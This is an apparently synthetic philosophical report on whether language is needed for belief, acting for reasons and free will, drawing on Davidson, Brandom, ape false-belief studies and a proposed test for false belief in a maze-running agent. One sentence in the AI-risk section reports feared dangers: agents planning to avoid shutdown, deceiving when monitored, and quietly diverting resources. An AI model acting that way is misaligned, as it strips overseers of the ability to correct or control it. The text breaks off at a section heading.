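# Agency and free will without language, and what they mean for AI risk

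## What the question asks

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a creature needs language to think, act for reasons or choose freely. Some hold that belief depends on speech, so that a dog or a newborn child has no beliefs in the full sense. Others credit animals, and even quite simple machines, with beliefs and goals. The dispute now has practical importance because many arguments about the dangers of AI start from the claim that a system could have goals and act on them against its builders' wishes. The AI systems that attract most attention today work largely in words, but others play games, steer vehicles or run machinery without them, and the arguments may or may not apply to those systems.

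The question is whether a system without language could have agency or free will in a sense that matters for AI risk. It has no single answer as it stands. Two people can agree on every fact about a chimpanzee and still disagree about whether it has agency, because one means pursuing goals and the other means being able to give reasons. The terms "without language", "free will" and "matters for AI risk" are just as ambiguous.

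### Five examples

Five cases are useful for testing the definitions. The simplest is a thermostat, which switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature. The second is a chess program, which compares possible moves and plays the one it rates highest. The third is a chimpanzee, the only living thing of the five. The last two, a text-free maze agent and a language agent, need some explanation.

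A neural network is a very large collection of numbers, arranged in layers, that turns one set of numbers (such as the brightness of each point in a picture) into another (such as a choice among four directions). Nobody writes its rules by hand. Engineers start with arbitrary values and run the network on many cases, while an automatic procedure adjusts the values to improve the output. In reinforcement learning, improvement means more reward. The system tries actions, a scoring rule returns a number, and the procedure makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The philosopher Dung explains in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that this training favours the greatest total reward over time, so the system learns to take steps that earn nothing immediately but make a later reward possible. The text-free maze agent is a network of this kind, trained without any human writing. It receives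 a picture of a maze, moves through it and scores when it reaches a target.

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing. It can produce whole essays by predicting one piece after another. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) describe the bare model as a statistical model of a large body of language, with no capacity to act except in response to prompts. Developers turn such a model into a language agent by adding software that lets it use tools and feeds the results back to it. In Chai and Railton's example, an agent buys a cinema ticket by checking the schedules, reading reviews, considering the user's tastes and paying, without a separate instruction for each step.

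### Four ways of being without language

In this report, "language" means a public language, which is a shared system of words or signs with grammar, such as English or a sign language. A system can lack language in several ways.

Being without language may simply mean producing no speech, writing or signs. But whether something produces language proves little about whether it understands language. A patient who cannot speak after a stroke may still follow a conversation well, and a navigation device plays recorded phrases without understanding them.

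Whether a machine produces language is a separate question from whether it was trained on human text. Some robots run on vision-language-action models, which are trained partly on language but output movements. A program trained without any text can still be shaped by the people who made it, since they chose the game, the rules and the reward.

Many philosophers care more about whether a creature takes part in a shared practice of speech, which involves interpreting what others tell it, making claims to them and responding when they object. A parrot produces words without doing any of this. Donald Davidson's argument that belief depends on language concerns this practice, so a machine would not meet his requirement merely by having a loudspeaker.

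Finally, a system may have no language of thought, a supposed inner code whose parts combine somewhat as words do in a sentence. A creature could have such a code without speaking or understanding any public language. Evidence that chimpanzees have no grammar therefore doesn't show that their thinking lacks sentence-like structure. The five examples are classified as follows.

| Example | Produces words | Human text in training | Shared practice of speech | Sentence-like inner code |
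|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Chess program | No | No | No | Arguably, if programmers wrote its rules as explicit symbols |
| Chimpanzee | No | No | No, apart from disputed cases of sign training | Disputed |
| Text-free maze agent | No | No | No | Not by design |
| Language agent | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Unclear |

### Belief, desire and the intentional stance

A concept is a component of thought that stands for a kind of thing or a property. Someone with the concept of a cat can think of animals that are quite different from each other as cats. On more demanding accounts, they must also understand that they could be wrong about whether an animal is a cat. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be. A sentence states its content, as when an observer reports that a mouse believes *that there is a cat on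 the left*. The observer supplies that sentence, and one point in dispute is whether the mouse needs anything like a sentence of its own to have this belief.

An intentional agent is a system that acts toward goals on the basis of belief-like and desire-like states. ("Intentional" is a technical term here, meaning "about something" rather than "deliberate".) In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher List (2024) defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to bring about, or rankings of such states. On these definitions, he finds good reason to count many AI systems as agents already.

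The usual test for such states comes from Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which distinguished three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. Someone taking the physical stance would trace the electrical events through the machine, which is hopeless in practice. Someone taking the design stance has an easier task, following the program's instructions and assuming that every part works as it should. Someone taking the intentional stance asks what the most rational move would be, given the goal of winning and the computer's information about the board. Dennett observed that the best programs of his day were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, so an opponent who hoped to win had to treat the machine much like an intelligent human player.

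People take the same stance toward animals. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict which way it will run without knowing how it was reared. Dennett's definition covers anything whose behaviour one can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He did not conclude that mice and chess computers really have beliefs, and he let sceptics speak of "belief-analogues" instead. He did insist that merely storing information is not enough. A man who owns an encyclopaedia in a language he cannot read possesses its information in a sense, but information possessed only in that sense could not guide a move in chess.

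Such a definition is easy to satisfy. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, applies it to a thermostat set to 65 degrees. On this description, the thermostat wants the room to be at that temperature, perceives that the air is colder and believes that it can warm the room by closing a switch, so it closes the switch. The description is harmless, but anyone who knows how the switch works can make the same prediction without it, and Dennett expected the intentional stance to be useful only where simpler kinds of prediction are impractical. List allows for a stronger reading, on which the success of such explanations is evidence that a system really is an agent, much as the success of physics is evidence that gravity exists. But a critic can accept all the predictions and still deny that the mouse has beliefs.

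### Agency has several dimensions

Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher, decline to look for one canonical definition of an agent. They describe agency through seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Representation: detecting and representing the surroundings, the system's own state and the behaviour open to it.
2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals, or a way of valuing outcomes, and spending energy or computation on them.
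3. Expectation: assigning expected values to the available behaviours.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of those values or other criteria.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: detecting when a situation or an outcome departs from expectation, and revising the expectation.
7. Autonomy: exercising the other six more or less without outside control.

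Chai and Railton do not include communication with other agents among the seven. They place it in a further group that belongs to more sophisticated agents, along with memory for particular past events, logical reasoning, self-reflection and self-regulation by norms.

Each system then has a profile instead of a single rank. A motion-sensitive light switch, which can only start a fixed response to a stimulus, has almost no agency, and a thermostat has only slightly more. The larva of a sponge cannot plan and has only the precursor of a nervous system, but it swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robotic vacuum cleaner can learn the map of a room and start itself when dust builds up. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call the larva and the vacuum cleaner agents, as long as we keep their limits in view. A grain of sand that drifts along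 the same path as the larva is not an agent. A chimpanzee scores well on every measure. The maze agent's profile is more uneven, since it may pursue its target efficiently but learn nothing new after training.

The list does not settle the dispute about language. A philosopher who thinks that representing something *as* a cat requires a concept, and that concepts require speech, will grant the chimpanzee "representation" only in a thin sense. Chai and Railton themselves note that even solitary human thinking typically uses language. Still, the list is a reasonable starting point because an experimenter can test an animal or a machine for each of the seven items without assuming that it has any words.

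Dung works with five dimensions of agency: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and what he calls intentionality, the ability to act for reasons. His standard for goal-directedness is low. A pocket calculator has no goals, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state, but a chess engine has some, because it can help an opponent to assume that it aims to capture the queen. For acting for reasons, he proposes a more demanding condition. It is enough to have beliefs and be able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them, though he leaves open whether less would do. His examples are humans and "perhaps intelligent animals". Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports a similar division in the wider literature. What he calls the standard view requires mental states,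 such as beliefs and desires, that cause intentional action, while the rival view places agency on a spectrum that begins with mere interaction.

The larva and the vacuum cleaner have a little agency and no language, whereas a bare language model has fluent language but may have little or no agency. Dung notes that ChatGPT starts acting only when prompted, and that a model that outputs only text cannot itself intervene in the world. Barandiaran and Almendros, cited by Fourie, go further and conclude that current large language models are not agents. Dung's point about intervening in the world has much less force against a language agent, which can run programs, send messages and spend money.

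### Free will

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002, revised 2022) describes free will as a significant kind of control over one's actions. Attempts to define this control focus mainly on two ideas, that the agent could have done otherwise and that the agent is the source of its actions. Many philosophers try to decide between versions of these ideas by asking what moral responsibility requires, since it seems unfair to blame someone for an action that was not up to her.

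The traditional threat to free will is determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together leave only one possible future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) condenses the classical argument into two premises: if someone acts of her own free will, she could have done otherwise, and if determinism is true, no one can do otherwise. The conclusion is that if determinism is true, no one acts of her own free will.

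Libertarians (unrelated to the political movement) accept that determinism would rule out free will, but hold that people are free. They must therefore say that determinism is false and that the future is in some way open when a person chooses.

Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Some deny that freedom requires the ability to do otherwise. Others accept this requirement but argue that a person in a deterministic world can have that ability in the sense that matters for freedom.

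Sceptics deny that anyone has free will. According to PhilPapers' *free will skepticism*, their standard argument has been that determinism is true and rules out free will; more recent sceptics add that undetermined actions wouldn't be free either, because they would be too much a matter of chance.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 1,758 people answered the question about free will. Of these, 59 per cent accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, 19 per cent libertarianism and 11 per cent the view that there is no free will (PhilPeople, *Free will*).

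None of these positions mentions language, but it may matter more to some than to others. If the sceptics are right, a system with language is no freer than one without it. Libertarians ask whether the choices of a chimpanzee or a maze agent are open in the way free will requires, and the answer does not obviously depend on language. Compatibilists have the most to disagree about among themselves, because they base free will on an agent's capacities and have to say which ones are needed. List requires an intentional agent that has alternatives to choose from and control over its actions. Others require an agent that can assess its own desires, or one that can give its reasons when asked, which may be hard to do without language.

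### What it would take to matter for AI risk

A capacity can matter because it makes a system harder to control. The dangers Chai and Railton describe include agents that plan to avoid being switched off, act deceptively when they detect monitoring, or quietly divert resources to themselves. This conduct seems to require goals and planning, but a machine could do great damage without deserving any blame. Free will is more relevant when people ask who is responsible afterwards. Even there, Fourie separates moral from legal agency, since a corporation can enter contracts and face lawsuits whether or not it is a moral agent.

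The inquiry starts with belief and desire, because most accounts of acting for reasons and of free will build on them. Next come test cases for those accounts: people who have lived without language and machines trained without text. Two further questions are which capacities arguments about AI risk depend on, and whether giving an artificial agent language makes it safer.

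## Whether belief and desire require language

The best-known argument that thought depends on language comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who set it out in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982). He claimed that a creature has no thoughts unless it can interpret what someone else says. By "thoughts" he meant propositional attitudes such as beliefs, desires and intentions, and he did not deny that dogs perceive things and learn. Nor did he think that thought reduces to speech, since he accepted that a speaker can have a thought for which she has no words.

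The argument runs as follows:

1. Every propositional attitude needs a background of beliefs.
2. Having a belief requires having the concept of belief.
3. Having the concept of belief requires having a language.
4. Therefore, having any propositional attitude requires having a language.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks dogs have beliefs has to reject at least one premise. In *Rational Animals*, Davidson put the word "argument" in quotation marks and conceded that readers could question his reasoning at several points.

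### The dog at the wrong tree

The dispute over the first premise starts from a story by another American philosopher, Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat, which runs toward an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this, so it rears up against the oak and barks. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would almost certainly be right.

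Davidson asked what exactly the dog believes. Suppose that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Does it believe that the cat went up the same tree as last time? These questions have answers for a person, who can believe that the cat is in the oak without knowing which tree is oldest. Replacing one description of a thing with another can therefore make a true report of a belief false. Davidson treated this feature, which philosophers call opacity, as a mark of propositional attitudes. But nobody knows how to tell whether a dog has one of these beliefs without the other. The same problem arises when we say that a dog knows its master is home. Davidson gave the example of a master who is both Mr Smith and the president of a bank, and he saw no way to decide whether the dog knows that the president of the bank is home.

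One way to avoid this problem is to attribute the belief without specifying how the dog thinks of the oak: *of* that oak, the dog believes that the cat went up it. Davidson replied that the dog must still think of the oak in some way. If it thinks of the oak as a tree, it needs some general beliefs about trees, for instance that they grow, have leaves or needles, and can burn. He gave no fixed list, but he thought that without many such beliefs there is no reason to say that the belief is about a tree. On this view, called the holism of belief, a belief gets its content from its place in a network of beliefs, so a creature must have many beliefs to have any.

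Holism is plausible for people. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, points out that we would not say someone believes a gun is in the desk drawer unless we thought she also believed that guns fire bullets and that drawers open. The step from holism to language is weaker, because it needs the further claim that only a speaker's behaviour is rich enough to support so many beliefs. Davidson illustrated the problem with a man who takes an apple when offered an apple or a pear. The man may prefer the fruit on his left, the red one, or the one he thinks cost more. Repeated trials make some of these readings more likely than others, but they don't show when he regards two options as the same, whereas a few questions might. Davidson admitted that such considerations fall short of a proof. At most they show that the evidence for an animal's beliefs fits many rival descriptions.

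Ludwig thinks that even this concedes too much to the sceptic. The dog barks up the tree, peers into the branches, runs around the trunk and settles down to wait. "The cat went up that tree" fits this behaviour, and so does "a furry animal with whiskers went up that oak", but "the cat turned into an acorn" does not. Ludwig suggests describing the dog's belief by the whole class of sentences that fit equally well. Each sentence alone credits the dog with too much sophistication, but the class shows how coarse its concepts are. He borrows an analogy that Davidson used for interpreting speech. We can record the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and having two scales doesn't mean that there is no temperature to record.

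Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, finds a logical gap in Davidson's argument as well. Even if propositional attitudes and sentences both have definite content, it does not follow that attitudes need sentences. That would follow if only language could have definite content, and Davidson gave no argument for this. Roskies also doubts that all human beliefs have such definite content.

Even if thought does need sentence-like structure, Roskies points out that this would not help Davidson, because a language of thought could supply it. Jerry Fodor, the main defender of a language of thought, held that believers need this inner code but not a public language. His view doesn't prove that dogs have such a code, but it does mean we can't conclude that a creature needs a public language just because its thoughts have structure.

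In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Glock (2000) defends a position between what he calls lingualism, the view that animals without language have no thoughts, and mentalism, the view that their thoughts differ from ours only in degree. He holds that animals can have simple thoughts. Glock believes that Davidson's points about opacity, concepts and holism show how far thought depends on language, but that none of them rules out simple thoughts. Even a correct report of such a thought is a little out of place, because a word like "tree" has connections in our language that go beyond anything in a dog's behaviour. The right lesson to draw from Malcolm's dog seems to be that its belief has fewer connections and a vaguer content than ours, and that the English sentence only approximates it.

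Davidson argued that predicting animals well by crediting them with beliefs does not show that they have beliefs. He gave the example of a heat-seeking missile. An observer who knows nothing about how it works may have no better explanation of its path than that it wants to destroy the aircraft and believes that turning left will do so. Davidson said this explanation would be reasonable but false. The missile turns as it does because its designers wanted to destroy aircraft and built it to do that. He granted that animals' range of behaviour is much closer to ours than a missile's is, and that we often have no better explanation of what animals do. But he still thought they lacked something, and he tried to identify it in the rest of his argument.

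### Whether a believer needs the concept of belief

Davidson argued that nobody can believe something without understanding that they might be mistaken. This understanding requires grasping the difference between a true belief and a false one, which involves having the concept of belief. Malcolm had held that a dog can believe a cat is in the tree without being aware of believing it, and that only the awareness requires language. Davidson thought that a creature incapable of this awareness is also incapable of belief.

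Murphy's teaching notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate the idea with the hammer orchid, whose lip looks like a female wasp. Male wasps try to mate with it and carry off its pollen. Murphy says that whether the wasp has made a mistake depends on whether it was trying to copulate or to produce offspring, and that no such distinction exists for a wasp. A man who embraced a plant shaped like a woman could have taken it for a woman, or could have known what it was and not cared. Unlike the wasp, he can have a false belief, because these are different states in him.

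Davidson supports the premise with an example of surprise. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. A creature with no prior belief might be startled in such a situation, but Davidson held that it could not be surprised, because surprise involves recognising that what one believed was false. On Ludwig's reconstruction, Davidson argues that nobody can have a general stock of beliefs without being liable to surprise about whether they are correct, and that surprise requires the concept of belief, so having beliefs requires that concept too.

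The test does not depend on speech. Davidson discussed Donald Weiss's example of Arthur, a very clever dog-like creature from another planet who lives alone and has no language. Arthur heats a piece of shiny metal and tries to hammer it into shape, but it will not bend. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his beliefs. Davidson objected to the loaded words in the story, but he agreed that if Arthur is surprised, then Arthur has beliefs and can reflect on them. Roskies considers this an important concession because it gives researchers something to look for in creatures that cannot talk.

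Ludwig doubts the first of the two steps. Some child psychologists have argued that children who can already speak pass through a stage at which they cannot recognise that an earlier belief of theirs was false. If they are right, those children have beliefs but cannot be surprised in Davidson's sense. Even if actual children do not pass through such a stage, children who do seem possible, and the premise is supposed to hold for any possible believer. Davidson's claim would also mean that an all-knowing being, which nothing could surprise, has no beliefs.

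Ludwig nevertheless accepts that believers need the concept of belief, for a different reason. He argues that a believer must be an agent, that an agent must have beliefs about which actions lead to which results, and that the concept of an action includes the concepts of belief, desire and intention. But this doesn't show that an agent needs the concept of an action. A rat may expect food when it presses a lever without classifying the pressing as an action or knowing that actions come from desires, even though we need the concept of action to describe what the rat is doing.

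Roskies's more basic objection is that a belief about one's own beliefs is itself a belief, so the ability to believe seems to come first. Bermúdez holds that a demanding kind of rationality requires thinking about one's own thoughts, but as Roskies says, that gives no reason to think that having any beliefs at all requires it.

### Two speakers and an object

Davidson argued that the concept of belief requires language because we get the idea of a false belief from interpreting other people. When someone says "it's raining" and the sky is clear, a listener has to distinguish the sentence the speaker takes to be true from the sentence that is true. We use the concept of belief to explain the difference. Davidson thought that without a public standard set by language, there would be no such difference to explain.

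Davidson developed this into an account he called triangulation. The name comes from surveyors, who locate a distant object by measuring its angle from two points a known distance apart. In his version, the two points are creatures that respond to the same object and to each other.

Murphy explains the account with two monkeys. Each screams and climbs a tree when a lion appears, and each comes to treat the other's scream as it would treat a lion. In poor light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other can see both the lion and the wrong reaction, so it has an example of a mistake. If the monkeys then start responding to wrong responses, they have begun to correct one another, and a rule such as "that isn't true" could develop from this practice. A monkey living alone could also fail to climb the tree, and would suffer for it, but Davidson claims that it would have no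 way to think of the failure as a mistake.

Triangulation is also meant to explain what a thought is about. A monkey's reaction to a lion has many causes, including the lion, the light reaching the monkey's eyes and the activity of its nerves. Davidson thought that the common cause of two creatures' reactions, in the world they share, helps to settle which of these causes a thought is about. In *Triangulation Triangulated*, Ludwig concludes that triangulation provides "minimal help" with the problem it is meant to solve.

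Davidson's third premise faces a problem because the monkeys are not speaking. Roskies sees nothing in triangulation that requires language rather than joint action or some other kind of communication. She also thinks triangulation presupposes the idea of an objective world that it was supposed to explain, because I must already treat another creature as part of a world outside me to learn from its reaction. Ludwig adds that the idea of error is also useful outside communication. A creature could use it to correct its own past beliefs when new evidence comes in, or to make sense of an animal that is barking up the wrong tree.

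Experiments on surprise support the same conclusion. In an experiment by Karen Wynn (1992), five-month-old infants watched a toy go behind a screen and then a second toy join it. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Psychologists widely use looking time to infer what infants expect, because infants look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations. The method also works with nonhuman primates, which have no language and show no sign of developing one. Roskies concludes that these creatures distinguish how things are from how they took them to be, since they compare what they expected with what they see and accept what they see when the two conflict.

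Davidson could answer that longer looking shows only that something in the infant has registered a mismatch. A thermostat registers a mismatch between the temperature and its setting, but it has no concept of error. Whether this reply works depends on how much "concept of belief" includes. Roskies's criticism centres on this question, and she distinguishes weak, intermediate and strong senses of the term.

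| Sense of "concept of belief" | Does having beliefs require it? | Does it require language? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be | Plausibly | No, if surprise in infants and other primates is good evidence |
| Intermediate: crediting oneself or others with states that represent the world | Davidson gives no clear argument that it does | Probably not, though the evidence is less settled |
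| Strong: understanding that others can have false beliefs and how they come to have them | No, since small children state their beliefs before they pass the tests | Disputed, because it depends on tests without words |

The usual measure of the strong sense is the false-belief test. A child sees a puppet put some chocolate in a cupboard and leave, then sees someone move the chocolate to a drawer, and has to say where the puppet will look for it. Children generally start to answer "in the cupboard" at about four. But a child of two or three can already say "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone would deny that she has a belief about the ball. The argument fails if the standard tests are accurate for her age group, because then believing does not require the strong concept. It also fails if the tests underestimate younger children and infants have the concept before they can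 talk, because then the concept does not require language.

Davidson argues that a believer needs the concept of belief and that this concept needs language, but no single sense of "concept of belief" makes both premises true. Roskies suggests the argument looks convincing because readers take the weak sense when they consider the first premise and the strong sense when they consider the second. Glock finds it the least persuasive of the arguments for lingualism, although Davidson favoured it.

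### False beliefs in apes and infants

It is still worth testing animals for the strong concept, because an ape that had it would meet Davidson's requirement without having a language. For a long time the results were discouraging. Roskies cites work by Hare and colleagues (2000) in which subordinate chimpanzees (which she misidentifies as rhesus monkeys) approached food near a dominant male only when he could not see it. By 2015 there was fair evidence that apes and monkeys track what others want and what they know or do not know, but no comparable evidence that they understood false belief.

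For *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues showed short films to 40 apes (19 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 7 orangutans) and recorded where the animals looked. In one film, a man watches a person in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. The man goes away, and the costumed figure runs off. The man then returns with a stick and walks toward the haystacks. Both haystacks are now empty, so an ape that relied only on where the figure really was would have no reason to favour one. Yet the apes tended to look first at the haystack where the man would wrongly expect to find the figure. A second film, in which someone steals a stone from one of two boxes, followed the same plan.

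A simpler explanation is that an ape could follow a rule that people search where they last saw something, without any idea of what those people believe. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed another, that apes might be responding to colours, shapes and movements in the films rather than to anything mental. Krupenye and colleagues tested Heyes's proposal by replacing the human figures with moving shapes, and the apes no longer made the same predictions.

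*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test* (Kano and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up study, made the rule about last sightings harder to apply. Before watching a film, some apes learned that a barrier blocked their view. Others learned that a barrier that looked the same from a distance was see-through up close. All of them then watched a man behind such a barrier while someone moved the object he wanted. The apes that had found the barrier opaque tended to expect him to search in the wrong place, but the others did not. Since both groups saw the same film, the difference must come from what they had learned about looking through the barrier. The apes could still have learned how a blocked view affects behaviour without having any notion of belief. But the rule would then have to include what the man could see, which would make it harder to distinguish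 from a simple understanding of his point of view.

Glances are also weak evidence. Apes had repeatedly failed earlier false-belief tests that required them to choose something, and the looking method came from research on human infants, where some findings have since proved hard to replicate. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) reported that 15-month-old infants look longer when an actor reaches for a toy in its true location, although she did not see it move there. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) reported that two-year-olds look ahead to the place where an actor falsely expects an object. In 2021, Kampis and colleagues, who included two of the three researchers from the 2007 study, repeated it as closely as they could with 160 children at two sites. They found no evidence that the children anticipated the actor's behaviour. Other laboratories have also had failures and mixed results with both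 kinds of task.

These failures weaken the claim that infants grasp false belief before they speak, which Roskies used against Davidson in 2015. Her argument works even if that claim is false, because children who gain the strong concept of belief only at about four still spend about two years talking about what they want and think without it. The studies also test whether a creature understands *someone else's* false belief. An ape that failed them all could still have false beliefs of its own, unless Davidson was right that believing requires the concept of belief.

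### Content from function

Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), and Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), tried to explain a belief's content by the function of an inner state rather than by speech. Learning is central to Dretske's account. Suppose that some state in a jay's brain occurs when a monarch butterfly is near. The jay eats a monarch, gets sick, and learns to avoid them. From then on the state makes the jay hold back, and it has this role because it indicates monarchs. Indicating monarchs is now its function, so when a different butterfly with similar markings triggers it, the jay misrepresents what is in front of it. Millikan relies more broadly on a history of selection, which includes evolution as well as learning. In her account, a state's content depends on what had to be true in the past for the parts of the animal that use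 the state to do their work. A frog's tongue strikes at small dark specks, and this fed the frog's ancestors only when the specks were food. The state that triggers the strike is therefore false when the speck is a pellet. Neither account relies on words, but both face a form of Davidson's question about the oak, since it is not obvious whether the frog's state represents a fly, food or a small dark thing.

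### A false belief in the maze agent

A machine that runs through mazes can go wrong without having a false belief, since the error may come from a bad habit or a fault. The arguments above leave three conditions for a false belief, none of which depends on language. First, the machine must have an inner state whose function is to represent how things are, so that it can misrepresent them. Second, that state must work together with others, including whatever plays the part of a desire, and guide behaviour in more than one situation. The third condition, which is more doubtful, is that the machine should respond to evidence that the state was wrong.

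If training by reward caused a pattern of activity in the network to control movement because the pattern tracked the target's position, then on Dretske's and Millikan's approach its function is to represent that position. The missile comparison is also weaker here, because the engineers did not choose the agent's route or write the rules that produce it. They wanted the agent to reach the target, just as the missile's designers wanted it to hit aircraft, but their desires alone do not explain how the agent finds its way.

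A simple version of the agent sees the whole maze at every step and keeps no memory. It could mistake another object for the target, but it could not keep representing the target as being where it used to be. To test for that kind of false belief, an experimenter could give the agent memory, let it see the target in the left-hand room, then block its view and move the target to the right-hand room. If the agent heads left, this proves little, because it may turn left in every maze, so she should start it from a new place or open a shortcut. If it takes different paths to the room where the target used to be, it is using information about a place. The case for a false belief becomes much stronger if she can also find the internal pattern that carries this information, and changing it to "right" sends the agent to the right. The case is stronger still if the agent starts to search elsewhere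 after finding the left-hand room empty.

The agent has to make this kind of correction while it acts. During training, many learning procedures compare the network's predicted reward with the reward it received, then adjust the network to reduce the difference. That comparison resembles surprise, but it is part of the learning procedure, which usually stops when training ends. A trained agent could keep returning to the same empty room without ever changing course. It would meet the first two conditions and fail the third, and whether it had a false belief would depend on how much weight one gives Davidson's idea that believers must be able to discover their mistakes.

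It is harder to say what the belief is about. Suppose that in every training maze the target was yellow and stood in the top right corner. In a new maze, the experimenter puts it somewhere else, and the agent still goes to the top right corner. The agent may want the target and falsely believe that it is in the corner, or it may want to reach the corner and have no false belief. Training rewarded both equally, so we can't tell from the training history alone which is true. As with Davidson's man with the apple, we have to identify belief and desire together. The experimenter can test which the agent wants by varying the target's colour and position, by letting the agent see that the corner is empty before it sets out, and by examining what its inner states respond to. An agent that wants the target should give up on a corner it has seen to be empty, while one that wants the corner should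 keep going. As with the dog, some fine distinctions will remain that no experiment settles, and the agent's belief will then be no more definite than the set of descriptions that fit.

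## Acting for reasons and being able to state them

A dog could have beliefs and desires and still not act for reasons. Many philosophers hold that a full agent acts for reasons that it can weigh, give up for better ones and state if asked. Some add that this requires language. If they are right, a chimpanzee or an AI system that navigates mazes without using text might pursue its goals efficiently without being an agent in this sense.

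### The space of reasons

The idea that reasons belong to a social practice owes much to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Suppose a shop assistant looks at a tie and says "this is green". An instrument could produce the same words just as reliably whenever light of the right wavelength hit it. Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that the assistant knows the tie is green only because she can also justify what she says, for instance by pointing out that the light is good and that people can usually tell colours in good light. When we call her state knowledge, we place it in what he called "the logical space of reasons", where people justify their claims to one another.

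Robert Brandom argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that making a claim requires knowing what follows from it and what would support it. A trainer could teach a parrot to say "that's red" whenever it sees something red, perhaps as accurately as a person does. But a person who says this knows that it implies the thing is coloured and isn't green, and that the thing's being scarlet would support it. The parrot knows none of this, so Brandom concludes that it is only making a noise. A claim commits the speaker to its consequences and allows others to ask for her grounds, in what he calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. Intentions are part of this game too, since someone who says what she is going to do takes on a commitment that others can ask her to justify.

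The example is more informative about speech than about action. A parrot that flies to red fruit when hungry, ignores it when full and leaves green fruit alone does connect red with other things in its behaviour. Brandom needs a further argument to show that only connections between claims can make something a reason.

John McDowell, in *Mind and World* (1994), holds that people exercise conceptual capacities freely, above all when they judge that something is the case. Two lines in a drawing may look unequal, but a person who knows the illusion can decline to believe that they are. Someone who accepts a conclusion because the evidence leaves no alternative still judges freely on his account, since she is responding to a reason. Animals perceive things and move themselves, but he thinks that their immediate biological needs structure their whole lives. People aren't born with this freedom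 either, since McDowell thinks that they develop their conceptual capacities as they acquire a language and grow into a culture (Bergamin 2016). This is one way something close to free will could depend on language.

Christine Korsgaard bases the difference between animals and people on reflection. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she describes a person who has a strong impulse, steps back from it and asks whether it gives her a reason to act. Korsgaard argues that an animal cannot do this, so it acts on instinct. Animals still learn from experience, and in *Self-Constitution* (2009) she counts them as agents. Kohler (2021) explains that they qualify in Korsgaard's account because they guide their movements by a representation that they form of the world. Plants and artefacts do not, although they also have an organisation that serves some end. People can also choose between reasons.

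### The step that brings in language

These four philosophers differ in many ways, but much of what they have in common fits an argument that Glock, the critic of lingualism, set out in 2019 in order to answer it. Niederl (2021), in *Practical Animal Reasoning*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. An agent can act in the light of a reason only if it can reflect on that reason.
2. To reflect on a reason, the agent must think of it as a reason and not merely as a fact.
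3. Thinking of something as a reason requires the concept of a reason.
4. Having the concept of a reason requires a language.
5. Animals other than humans have no language.
6. Therefore, these animals cannot act in the light of reasons.

The only step in this argument that involves language is the claim that having the concept of a reason requires it. Korsgaard's account of reflection does little to support that claim. Stepping back from an impulse requires some awareness of what is moving you, but it isn't obvious that this awareness requires words. Someone could accept her whole account and still expect to find reflection in a creature without language, or in a machine that monitored its own impulses. Support for the claim comes mainly from Sellars, Brandom and McDowell, who think that we learn what it is for one thing to count in favour of another by learning to justify what we say.

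Glock partly agrees with them. Small children answer "why?" with "because", and he takes this to show a partial grasp of the concept of a reason. But at most this shows that some language is enough for a partial grasp, and a creature might still be able to have one without language. Niederl thinks this is possible, applying Glock's own criteria for having a concept and citing research suggesting that animals attribute intentions to others. But the research can only remove an obstacle to this view, because a chimpanzee may know what another chimpanzee is after without having any idea that this goal is a good or bad reason for what the other does.

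Glock rejects the claim that acting for a reason requires being able to reflect on it. He argues that a creature could not learn to reflect on its reasons unless it already had some, so he separates the two abilities in *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals* (2019). A lingualist could reply that children acquire them together. Keil, in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, a response to Glock, quotes Wittgenstein's remark that "light dawns gradually over the whole". Children may come to act for reasons gradually, without either ability having to come first.

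I think a more ordinary case shows what the two sides disagree about. A driver brakes because a child has run into the road. She acts for a reason but has no time to reflect on it. The lingualist can point out that she could reflect on it, and would if asked afterwards, but then he has to explain how an ability she did not use bears on why she braked. If a dog stops at the kerb because a car is coming, the car seems to explain the dog's stopping in much the same way as the child explains the driver's braking.

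### Facts as reasons

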